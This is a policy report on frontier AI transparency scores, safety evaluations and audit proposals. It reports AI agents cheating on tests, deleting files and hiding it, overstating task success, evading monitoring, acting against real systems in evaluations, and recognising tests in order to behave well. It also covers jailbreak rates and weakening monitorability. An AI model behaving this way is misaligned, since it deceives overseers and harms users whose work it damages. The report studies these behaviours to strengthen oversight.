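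Under the 2025 rules, a developer that lacks information because a supplier holds it still earns the point if it says so and names the supplier. The same generally applies if a contract forbids disclosure. This is fair to small companies that rent their computing power, but it can produce odd results. For example, Writer earned every available point for usage data, although Wan and colleagues report that the company lacks key information about how its customers use its models.

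Companies also score points for publishing what is easy to publish. All 13 published their terms of use and a log of changes to the model. Both serve the companies' own interests, since terms of use help them in court and a change log helps their customers. Test results that show a model's abilities are good marketing, but results on its dangers can attract lawsuits. IBM's near-perfect score needs to be interpreted with this in mind, because IBM has fewer secrets that a rival would want and fewer dangers to report. It estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build, while the most capable models already cost hundreds of millions in 2023. The companies thought to use the most computation disclose the least about their use of it.

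The total also doesn't show which points a company earned. In an invented example, two developers, Alder and Birch, satisfy the same 45 indicators. Alder earns five more by publishing the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities, the code needed to repeat them, the names of the outsiders who tested the model before release, evidence that its safeguards work, and the thresholds at which it would hold a model back. Birch publishes none of these but earns five more by disclosing its computing provider, its main sales channels, the software protocols its model supports, how it numbers its versions, and how far it compresses the model to make it cheaper to run.

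Alder and Birch both score 50. If Birch's model could help someone break into a hospital network, its score would not show it. The subtotals for the three groups would hardly help, because four of Birch's five points fall in the same group as Alder's. A reader would have to look at the individual indicators.

Weighting the indicators could separate the two companies, but the ranking would depend on whose priorities set the weights. If each of Alder's five extra indicators counted three times, the maximum would be 110 and Alder would lead by 60 to 50. If Birch's five counted three times instead, Birch would lead by the same margin. A hospital choosing software might prefer the second weighting because version numbers and compression can both change how a product behaves from one month to the next.

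The best argument for equal weights is that, although crude, they do not build one reader's priorities into the total. Bommasani and colleagues note that combining many small indicators into one score is standard in the social sciences, as in the United Nations' Human Development Index. They also publish every indicator, score and justification, so anyone who disagrees with the total can calculate another. This helps researchers who are able to do the calculation, but is less help to the many people who will see only the ranking. For frontier policy, the few indicators on risk tests, safeguards and thresholds are more informative than the total.

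Bommasani and colleagues argue that relying on public evidence lets other people check the scores and means that a company that wants a better score has to inform the public, not just the researchers. But the index therefore misses what companies tell governments in private. If a developer moved its risk assessments from its website to a confidential filing in California, its score would fall even if officials learned more than before. Partnership on AI also sees a shift toward private disclosure, and warns that it cannot create the trust and accountability that public disclosure can.

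### Does disclosure change anything?

There is reasonable evidence that scoring companies makes them publish more. Companies released new information for the 2024 edition, and some later disclosed security measures because of the index. An earlier study found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their model weights had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures, and Wan and colleagues report that the index prompted some of them to do so. This pressure seems to have limits, however. Five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, were scored, and all five received between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid the bottom of the table but see little to gain from reaching the top.

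It is much less clear whether disclosure makes developers behave more safely. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. But according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain limits. All four had published their safety frameworks. Publication let outsiders notice the retreat but did not stop it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) brought the retreat to a wider audience. The companies might have retreated further if nobody had been watching, but this is hard to test.

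Lawmakers are the clearest example of a group that uses the information. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 index influenced the EU AI Act's transparency rules for general-purpose models and a bill in the US Congress. Business customers may be another group. The three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to companies, which take on some of a model's risks when they build it into a product and so have reason to ask questions. But Amazon, which the researchers put in the same category, scored only 39, and four companies are too few to support a conclusion. Watchdog groups also make some use of disclosures, as the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex showed. There is little sign that ordinary users read them.

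New laws offer a better test than voluntary scorecards because they require disclosure even from companies that would rather not provide it. In the 2025 index, companies that had signed all or part of the EU Code of Practice averaged 11 points more than those that had not, but the difference falls to 4 points without IBM. Wan and colleagues do not think the Code caused the difference, since it appeared midway through their work. They do expect the EU's mandatory summaries of training data to raise scores in later editions, and they matched their indicators to the official template so that they could measure the effect. If the summaries appear and scores rise, that will show that the law produced disclosure. Finding out whether it also changed how companies collect data would require comparing their practices before and after the law took effect.

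## How can tests show that a model is safe enough?

A test can show that a model is safe enough only if someone has decided what "enough" means. That standard can limit what the model is able to do, set a minimum strength for its safeguards, cap the estimated risk, or require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### What a safety standard can require

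Safety frameworks rely mostly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must take further precautions, such as strengthening its safeguards or delaying a release. A model below the threshold counts as safe because it cannot do the dangerous task. To show this, the developer needs difficult tests that the model fails even when testers help it perform as well as it can.

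Anthropic's current framework, which took effect in July 2026, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company whose models do much of its research could advance faster than anyone can test the results. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Automated research must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to, for example, more computing power.

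It is unclear whether Anthropic has reached this threshold, even though the threshold is numerical. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive access to the company's internal evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty range, about 1.3 to 3 times, includes values on both sides of the threshold. AI may also have been speeding up research during the later part of the comparison period, in which case the true ratio is higher. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence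 that METR found most informative.

A model that crosses a capability threshold may still be safe to release if its safeguards are strong enough. Testers can measure the strength of safeguards by the share of attacks that succeed or by the time an expert needs to break them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has used the second measure. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's announcement of AISI's first trends report, the institute's testers needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours, roughly 40 times as long, in a later one.

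AISI could still bypass the safeguards of every system it tested. A standard that allowed no bypass would have failed every model, so a workable one has to state how much effort a bypass should take, and for what kind of attacker. A safeguard that takes an expert several hours to bypass would stop a casual user but probably not a well-funded group. People can also disagree about how serious a bypass is, as they did over a reported flaw in the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

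A limit on estimated risk takes into account the model's ability, its safeguards and how often people will try to cause harm. Suppose that 200 people a year try to use the model from the invented case against hospitals, that 5 percent of them get past its safeguards, and that its coaching raises their chance of success from 2 to 12 percent. The model would then add one successful attack a year (200 × 0.05 × 0.10). A regulator could compare that figure with a limit, much as aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. However, tests can inform only the estimates for safeguards and coaching, and the number of attackers is a guess. If each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27.

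A safety case can use all of this evidence. The developer makes a claim about the model for a particular use and explains why the evidence supports it. A reviewer accepts or rejects the argument as a whole. This approach suits a field in which no single measurement is good enough, but it makes the standard depend heavily on the reviewer's judgment.

### The main kinds of test

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to models. It then calculates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder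 tasks with checkable answers.

Progress is slower where success depends on judgment. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A threshold therefore has to specify the kind of ability it covers. It also has to set a suitable success rate, because a 50% rate is convenient for comparing models, but an attacker who can retry may need a much lower one.

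Scores can also be too high. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had each of the 1,518 runs audited. Under the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Models solved only 26.1 percent of the tasks honestly. Strict warnings reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent.

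In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported near-perfect pass rates on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, without checking for cheating. An inflated score makes a model look more dangerous than it is. That is safer than understating the danger, but it still misinforms officials about what models can do.

Human uplift trials measure how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both a harmless task that resembles part of a dangerous one. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use the model. The difference in their success is the uplift. Anderljung and colleagues raised the question of what an attacker could manage without the model. Uplift trials can answer it, but capability evaluations cannot, because a novice may be unable to put a model's knowledge into practice.

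These trials are slow and expensive, and small ones give imprecise results. In a hypothetical trial with 50 people in each group, five succeed with the model and two without it. The difference is 6 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from about −4 to +16. The model might not help at all, or it might multiply a novice's chances by five, so a company would be wrong to treat this result as proof of no uplift.

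Sometimes no control group is possible. METR's assessment of Anthropic estimates a kind of uplift, but METR could not observe the company working without AI over the same period. It had to compare Anthropic with its own past, when its staff and computing power were also different. Mowshowitz reports that METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

Attacks on safeguards, often called red teaming, measure how well a model refuses harmful requests. The security startup Gray Swan tests 54 models with attacks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, some in a single message and others over a longer conversation. It publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which went online on December 1, 2026. A single attempt broke the chemical safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4 percent of the time and its biological safeguards 2.9 percent of the time. For Google's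 Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7 and 6.2 percent.

Gray Swan also runs public contests, in which people can invent attacks and change them as they go. Between them, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages from November 16 to 27. Their attacks succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8 percent of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.3 percent against the most resistant model to 11.4 percent against the least resistant.

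Tests of conduct examine what a model does when nobody is trying to misuse it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test of cheating, which covers 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted about 9 gigabytes of files that another team was still using and did not report it.

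| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating, percent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

The large gaps in this table are informative, but the small ones may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Each rate is also an average over 25 scenarios, so it can hide where the cheating happens. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent, and so would a model that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. A company whose work resembled the one bad scenario would see much more cheating from the first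 model.

CyberScoop reported that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and that the researchers suspected training methods were responsible. Gray Swan's results fit that explanation, since Anthropic and Google both have newer models that cheat far less than their older ones. Cheating also matters outside tests. Faisal describes research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

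Monitoring after release tests a model in real use instead of invented scenarios. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, drawn from a public dataset and from the traffic of her own organization, Transluce. About 2 percent of sessions contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and about 2 percent contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it could not convert.

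The sessions come from two sources and may not represent coding agents in general, but the study does give a rate, unlike lists of incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue of agents that acted clearly against their users' intentions, contains 44 cases, 25 of which involved both exceeding the task and some deception. Nobody knows how many other sessions went well or how many similar cases went unnoticed, so the count cannot show whether agents are becoming safer.

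### What 300 clean trials prove

If testers attack a model 300 times and no attack succeeds, the model's true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5 percent. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, or 1 percent for 300 attacks.

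After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 percent. If users and attackers made a million attempts a day, a 1 percent failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The test leaves that possible but does not show that it is likely. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three million trials without a failure. If one of the 300 trials had failed, the limit would be about 1.6 percent.

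By the same arithmetic, showing that an airliner fails no more than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of flight without a failure. Engineers therefore combine flight tests with an analysis of each part and of what happens when it breaks. They can do this because they understand how an aircraft works. AI developers understand much less about how a model produces its answers, so they depend more on tests.

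Real attackers also violate the assumption of independence. An attacker whose request fails will change it, look for advice or try a weakness that worked on another model. Attackers search for an input missing from the collection that testers drew on, and once they find one that works, they can reuse and share it. A model might therefore have no failures for months and then thousands in a day, even though the model hasn't changed.

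The average success rate of attacks is a poor guide to what the best attackers can do, because attackers' results vary widely. In Gray Swan's contest, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model, and those who did averaged 133 breaks each. If every message had the average 2.8 percent chance of success, only about 6 percent of people who sent 100 messages would have failed every time, but 74 percent of all participants never succeeded. Some of them probably gave up after a few messages, but differences in skill and the repeated use of working methods must explain much of the gap.

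Similar trials add less information than independent ones. If the 300 clean trials were only variations on ten techniques, and the variations of a technique tended to fail together, they would be worth little more than ten independent clean trials, for which the upper limit is about 26 percent. Testers who report the number of attacks should therefore also report how different the attacks were.

Agents can influence one another too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents rarely cheated alone, but 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A company that tests agents one at a time and then deploys them in teams could therefore measure a cheating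 rate of 2 percent in testing and see 44 percent in deployment. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages before the break-in at Hugging Face in July, so a test of one agent would have missed an important part of what went wrong.

### Why a passed test can mislead

Testers learn what a model did under their conditions, which may be less than it can do. Getting a model to show its full ability, called elicitation, can require extra training, better software tools, more attempts or more computing power. If testers give a model an hour and a simple setup, and users later give it a week and better tools, a reassuring result may reflect the limits of the testing. Companies under pressure to release a model have little reason to spend more on testing how dangerous it is.

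Strong elicitation has risks of its own. AISI gave agents internet access in a cybersecurity evaluation, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real people and systems. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By October it could resume most of its evaluations. Testers have to choose between a realistic test and a well-contained one, which may understate what a model can do.

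A model may also recognize that it is being tested. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has found that its newer models can often do this and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of its conduct.

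A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently. But in the worst case, it always behaves well when it suspects a test, and only 4 percent of the trials would provide evidence about its ordinary behavior. Only 12 of 300 clean trials would then count, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1 percent to about 22 percent. More realistic tests can help much more than additional trials of the same kind, because models recognize many tests by their inconsistent data or by unnatural responses from simulated tools.

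Other tests become obsolete as models improve. Once a model solves nearly every task in a set, its score shows only that its ability is at least that high, so a developer can't use the score to prove that the model is below a threshold. Most of the tasks in METR's original time-horizon suite took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). Those tasks are too short to measure models that can handle 27-hour tasks, so Kinniment and colleagues had to add longer ones.

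Longer tasks are expensive because people have to complete them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two specialists complete every task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. At the current pace, models would double their time horizon within four months of the suite's completion. Testers could save money by estimating difficulty less precisely, but they would then know less about where a threshold lies.

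### Making the evidence stronger

The usual response to these problems is to combine several kinds of evidence. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI uses fixed tests, monitoring during training, monitoring of internal use, and AI agents that search for misbehavior. If four methods each missed a fault 20 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, all four would miss it only 0.16 percent of the time. If they shared a weakness, that figure could be as high as 20 percent. A fifth method adds most when it can fail only for reasons that don't affect the other four.

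METR's work on GPT-5 in 2025 shows how different sources of evidence can support one another. Low scores could have meant that the model was holding back, so METR used another AI to review the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely and uncovered many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that neither the scores nor the monitoring results were misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) warns that extending this approach to more capable models will take considerable work.

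That warning now looks justified. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. AISI's tests indicate that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. A developer can no longer assume that reviewing its next model's written reasoning will be as informative as reviewing GPT-5's was, so it has to test the monitoring as well as the model.

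A developer with a safety margin acts before its measurements reach the level it considers dangerous, to allow for errors that better evidence cannot remove. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to include a margin when they define acceptable risk. Its size should depend partly on how often the developer tests. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 3.2-fold in six months. A developer that considered a 100-hour horizon dangerous and tested twice a year would therefore have to act at about 32 hours, and earlier still if it suspected weak elicitation. Public models already have horizons of 27 hours on some tasks.

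Large safety margins delay useful products and can require expensive safeguards for models that turn out to be harmless. A company may also lose customers to a competitor with a smaller margin, which is an argument for setting a minimum by law. But a legislature would then have to choose a number while experts still disagree about what the tests measure.

Safety cases make such choices visible. In the invented example, the company could claim that offering its model to vetted customers through its own servers would not materially increase successful attacks on hospitals. It could support the claim with an uplift trial, the time expert attackers needed to break the safeguards, and evidence that it quickly detects and closes abusive accounts. It would also have to state its assumptions that nobody steals the weights, that the volunteers in the trial resemble real attackers, and that the model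 behaves in use as it did in the tests.

A reviewer can question each assumption separately and see which conclusions depend on it, which a single pass mark would not allow. If someone steals the weights, the evidence on safeguards and closed accounts becomes irrelevant, but the uplift trial still counts. If a new version recognizes tests more often, the company has to repeat its tests of conduct but perhaps not its check on account closures.

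The main objection is that developers write the safety case for their own product and can choose the evidence that suits them. Older industries have had this problem. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that its safety case had been little more than a paperwork exercise. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long service record.

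Independent review reduces this danger, and so does committing in writing to what would prove the case wrong. The company in the invented example could promise to suspend access if experts broke its safeguards in less than a day, or if more than a set number of abusive accounts stayed open for a week. It would have to choose those numbers before seeing the results.

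## Who checks the developers?

A safety case or test result is only the developer's account until someone else checks it. The checker could work for the developer, an audit firm, a nonprofit or a government. Checkers differ in what they can see, how well they understand it, how free they are to criticize, and whether they can force the developer to cooperate.

### The possible checkers

Internal teams see the most because they work with the model every day. They know which tests went badly and can raise a problem before release. But they depend on the company for pay and promotion, and executives who want a release can overrule them.

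Paid auditors have experience sampling records, questioning staff and signing written opinions. Their access depends on their contract, unless a statute sets it, as in Illinois from 2028. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR usually know more about testing models. A nonprofit funded by donations doesn't need a developer's fee, but the developer must still invite it, and may choose not to do so again if it disliked the last report.

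US government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also need a company's permission to examine its models. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes a June executive order that asks companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that CAISI has no legal authority to regulate. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access and fine a company that refuses.

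Another model is bank supervision, in which the Federal Reserve assigns standing teams of examiners to the largest US banks. The examiners read internal reports and question managers throughout the year. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines supervision as giving officials both information-gathering powers and significant discretion. Because discretion is risky, the article would allow supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal is important enough to justify the risk, and supervision could work. It concludes that supervising frontier developers meets all three conditions.

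Even supervisors with full access can fail. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that Fed supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. Examiners who spend years working with one company may also come to share its view of what is normal.

| Checker | Access | Skill | Independence | Power to compel |
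|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Nearly everything | High | Low | None beyond the company's own rules |
| Paid auditor | Set by contract or statute | Strong on records, uneven on models | Depends on who chooses and pays | Only what a statute provides |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to | High for testing models | Fairly high, but needs invitations | None |
| Government tester | Voluntary in the US, compulsory in the EU | High, with few staff | Free of company fees, open to political pressure | None for CAISI, fines for the AI Office |
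| Resident supervisor | Continuous, by law | Would have to be built up | Free of company fees, may grow too close | Strong |

### What each level of access can verify

A checker with an ordinary account can test the product that customers get. In the invented hospital case, the checker could ask for help with a break-in and record how often the model refuses. The checker could not tell from a refusal whether the model lacks the ability or a filter blocked the request. The checker also could not see models that the company uses only internally.

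A developer can go further and provide a version with its safeguards off and its written reasoning visible. The checker can then measure what the model is able to do and look in its reasoning for signs that it is holding back or has recognized the test. METR relied on GPT-5's written reasoning when it judged that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

A checker with access to the weights, usually on the developer's own machines, can train the model further to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. The checker can also confirm that the company released the model it tested, by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights with one taken from the model in use. The checker cannot learn from the weights what managers knew when they approved the release.

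A checker needs internal records to verify what a company did. Test logs show whether the company ran every test it promised, including those with bad results, and minutes show who approved the release and on what evidence. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group ARI's blueprint for federal law, combines model tests with inspections because they catch different failures. A test can show that a model crossed a threshold and the company did nothing, while an inspection can show that the company never ran the test.

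Staff interviews can uncover what nobody wrote down. An examiner could ask the testers in the hospital case whether anyone had pressed them to repeat a test until the model passed. They are more likely to answer frankly if their managers are out of the room and the law protects them from retaliation.

### Audits so far

METR has done much of the published work that resembles an audit of a frontier developer. Examples include its work on GPT-5, a test in which it attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring, and its estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It also investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face.

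METR could find flaws in the monitoring and estimate the speedup only because it had access that ordinary users lack. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind the estimate, so readers have to trust METR's judgment instead of the company's.

Each of these projects depended on the developer's consent and addressed a narrow question. None checked whether a company had followed its whole safety framework.

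### Compliance and adequacy

An auditor can check whether a developer follows its own rules (compliance) or whether those rules are good enough (adequacy). Suppose the framework in the hospital case requires the company to hold back any model that completes more than half of 40 simulated break-ins, and the model completes 18. An auditor who confirms that count from the logs will report that the company complied. But the limit is too high if real hospital networks are easier to break into than the simulated ones, or if one success in 40 is enough for an attacker, and a compliance audit would not detect this.

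Checking compliance is much less work than judging adequacy. King compares checking compliance to a professor glancing at an essay to see that it answers the question, whereas judging adequacy is like assessing the essay's arguments. Judging adequacy also involves deciding how much risk the public should bear, which is partly a political question. Illinois's annual audit covers only compliance.

### ARI's plan

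ARI would have the government judge both questions at first, and always judge the second. Its plan covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would publish frameworks covering five areas of risk: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks and could not later accept a lower margin of safety.

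In phase one, government examiners do all the checking. Some test the models, and a standing team examines each company's practices, an approach patterned on the Federal Reserve's supervision of large banks. ARI starts this way because it thinks there is no healthy market of private verifiers today.

Phase two begins in a risk area only after a designated official, such as the secretary of commerce, certifies that there are enough accredited private verifiers to cover it. The government and one verifier chosen by the developer then each examine the company. In phase three, two private verifiers examine it, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government. Throughout, the government still does some of the examinations in every area, so that its staff stay in practice and can reproduce the verifiers' work. If two examinations of the same company differ markedly, that triggers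 a review.

The private verifiers can judge only compliance. Government officials decide whether frameworks are adequate, and only they can impose penalties. The plan therefore still works if a private market never develops, though it would need many more public examiners.

ARI's plan for overseeing verifiers borrows from company accounting. US public companies hire and pay their own auditors. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it emerged that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from the company. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can punish them. ARI's proposed regulator would similarly accredit and inspect verifiers.

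The comparison has limits. Accountants apply detailed rules developed over decades, and they audit thousands of companies, so an audit firm can survive losing a client. There are only a handful of frontier developers. ARI would cap the share of a verifier's revenue that comes from any one developer. Under a cap of 20 percent, for example, a verifier with no other business would need at least five developers as clients. If six developers each had two verifiers in every risk area, there would be 12 engagements per area, enough under that cap for only two verifiers that specialize in it. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market, and in one this small it would probably have to be high.

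### The FRONTIER Act

A U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), relies on private verifiers much sooner. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four cosponsors on July 23, 2026. It sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Outside check |
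|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum; has trained or begun training a model above 10^26 operations | None, but must publish a report on each new model and report incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Annual audit of compliance |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | The same audit, plus continuous assessment of adequacy |

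Each large developer chooses its own compliance auditor, who needs relevant expertise but no license. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may access any records, systems and staff reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

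Very large developers must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), which they again choose themselves, from those the Commerce Department has licensed. The IVO judges whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate. It reports at least every six months to the developer and the department at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate the findings first. The developer has 14 days to say how it will correct any weaknesses, and the IVO then gives its opinion of the response. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary can consider an emergency order.

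The listed penalties, up to $1 million a day, apply to a developer that fails to hire an IVO, denies it access or does not respond to its report. They do not expressly cover a developer that responds by rejecting the recommended correction, though regulations could address this. The adequacy duty takes effect a year after the department first licenses an IVO that can take on the work, so a shortage of qualified applicants could delay it indefinitely.

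King, who supports the bill, points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion before earning any revenue and still not count as very large. The large category also requires revenue, so such a company would escape the compliance audit too. He also objects that the department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation.

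According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on outside audits of catastrophic risk, and the sponsors aimed the clause at laws such as Illinois's. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry pushback against the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft that preceded the bill.

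As of early December, Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill's July referral to two House committees as the latest action. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill that month and add rules on containing models. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

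### The White House Accord

Meanwhile, the main federal plan for outside audits is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

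1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the teams and receives the auditors' reports.

On December 3 the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed on deadlines. By December 31, 2026, each is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for the controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, adds that the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance.

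The companies have to hire auditors a month before they need standards to audit against, which is an odd order. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on December 31, even if no auditor had examined anything. The White House also has not defined the "critical areas" that the controls should monitor, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

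The Accord also sets no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalizing self-regulation. A company that falsely claimed to have kept its commitments might still be sued under other laws. California's case against OpenAI already includes a claim about deceptive safety promises.

Supporters can reply that six rivals have accepted the principle of an outside audit, more than a year before Illinois's requirement takes effect, and that the Accord mentions possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start". The Accord will be easier to judge once the companies name their auditors and say what the auditors will be allowed to see.

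### Objections to private auditors

Under both the Accord and the FRONTIER Act, developers choose and pay the people who check them. The bill prevents a developer from tying a compliance auditor's fee to the result, but an auditor that writes a harsh report may still lose next year's contract. King expects competition to reward good work, since developers will avoid verifiers that are known to be slow or incompetent, or that charge more. That competition would favor efficient verifiers, but it gives developers no reason to choose strict ones.

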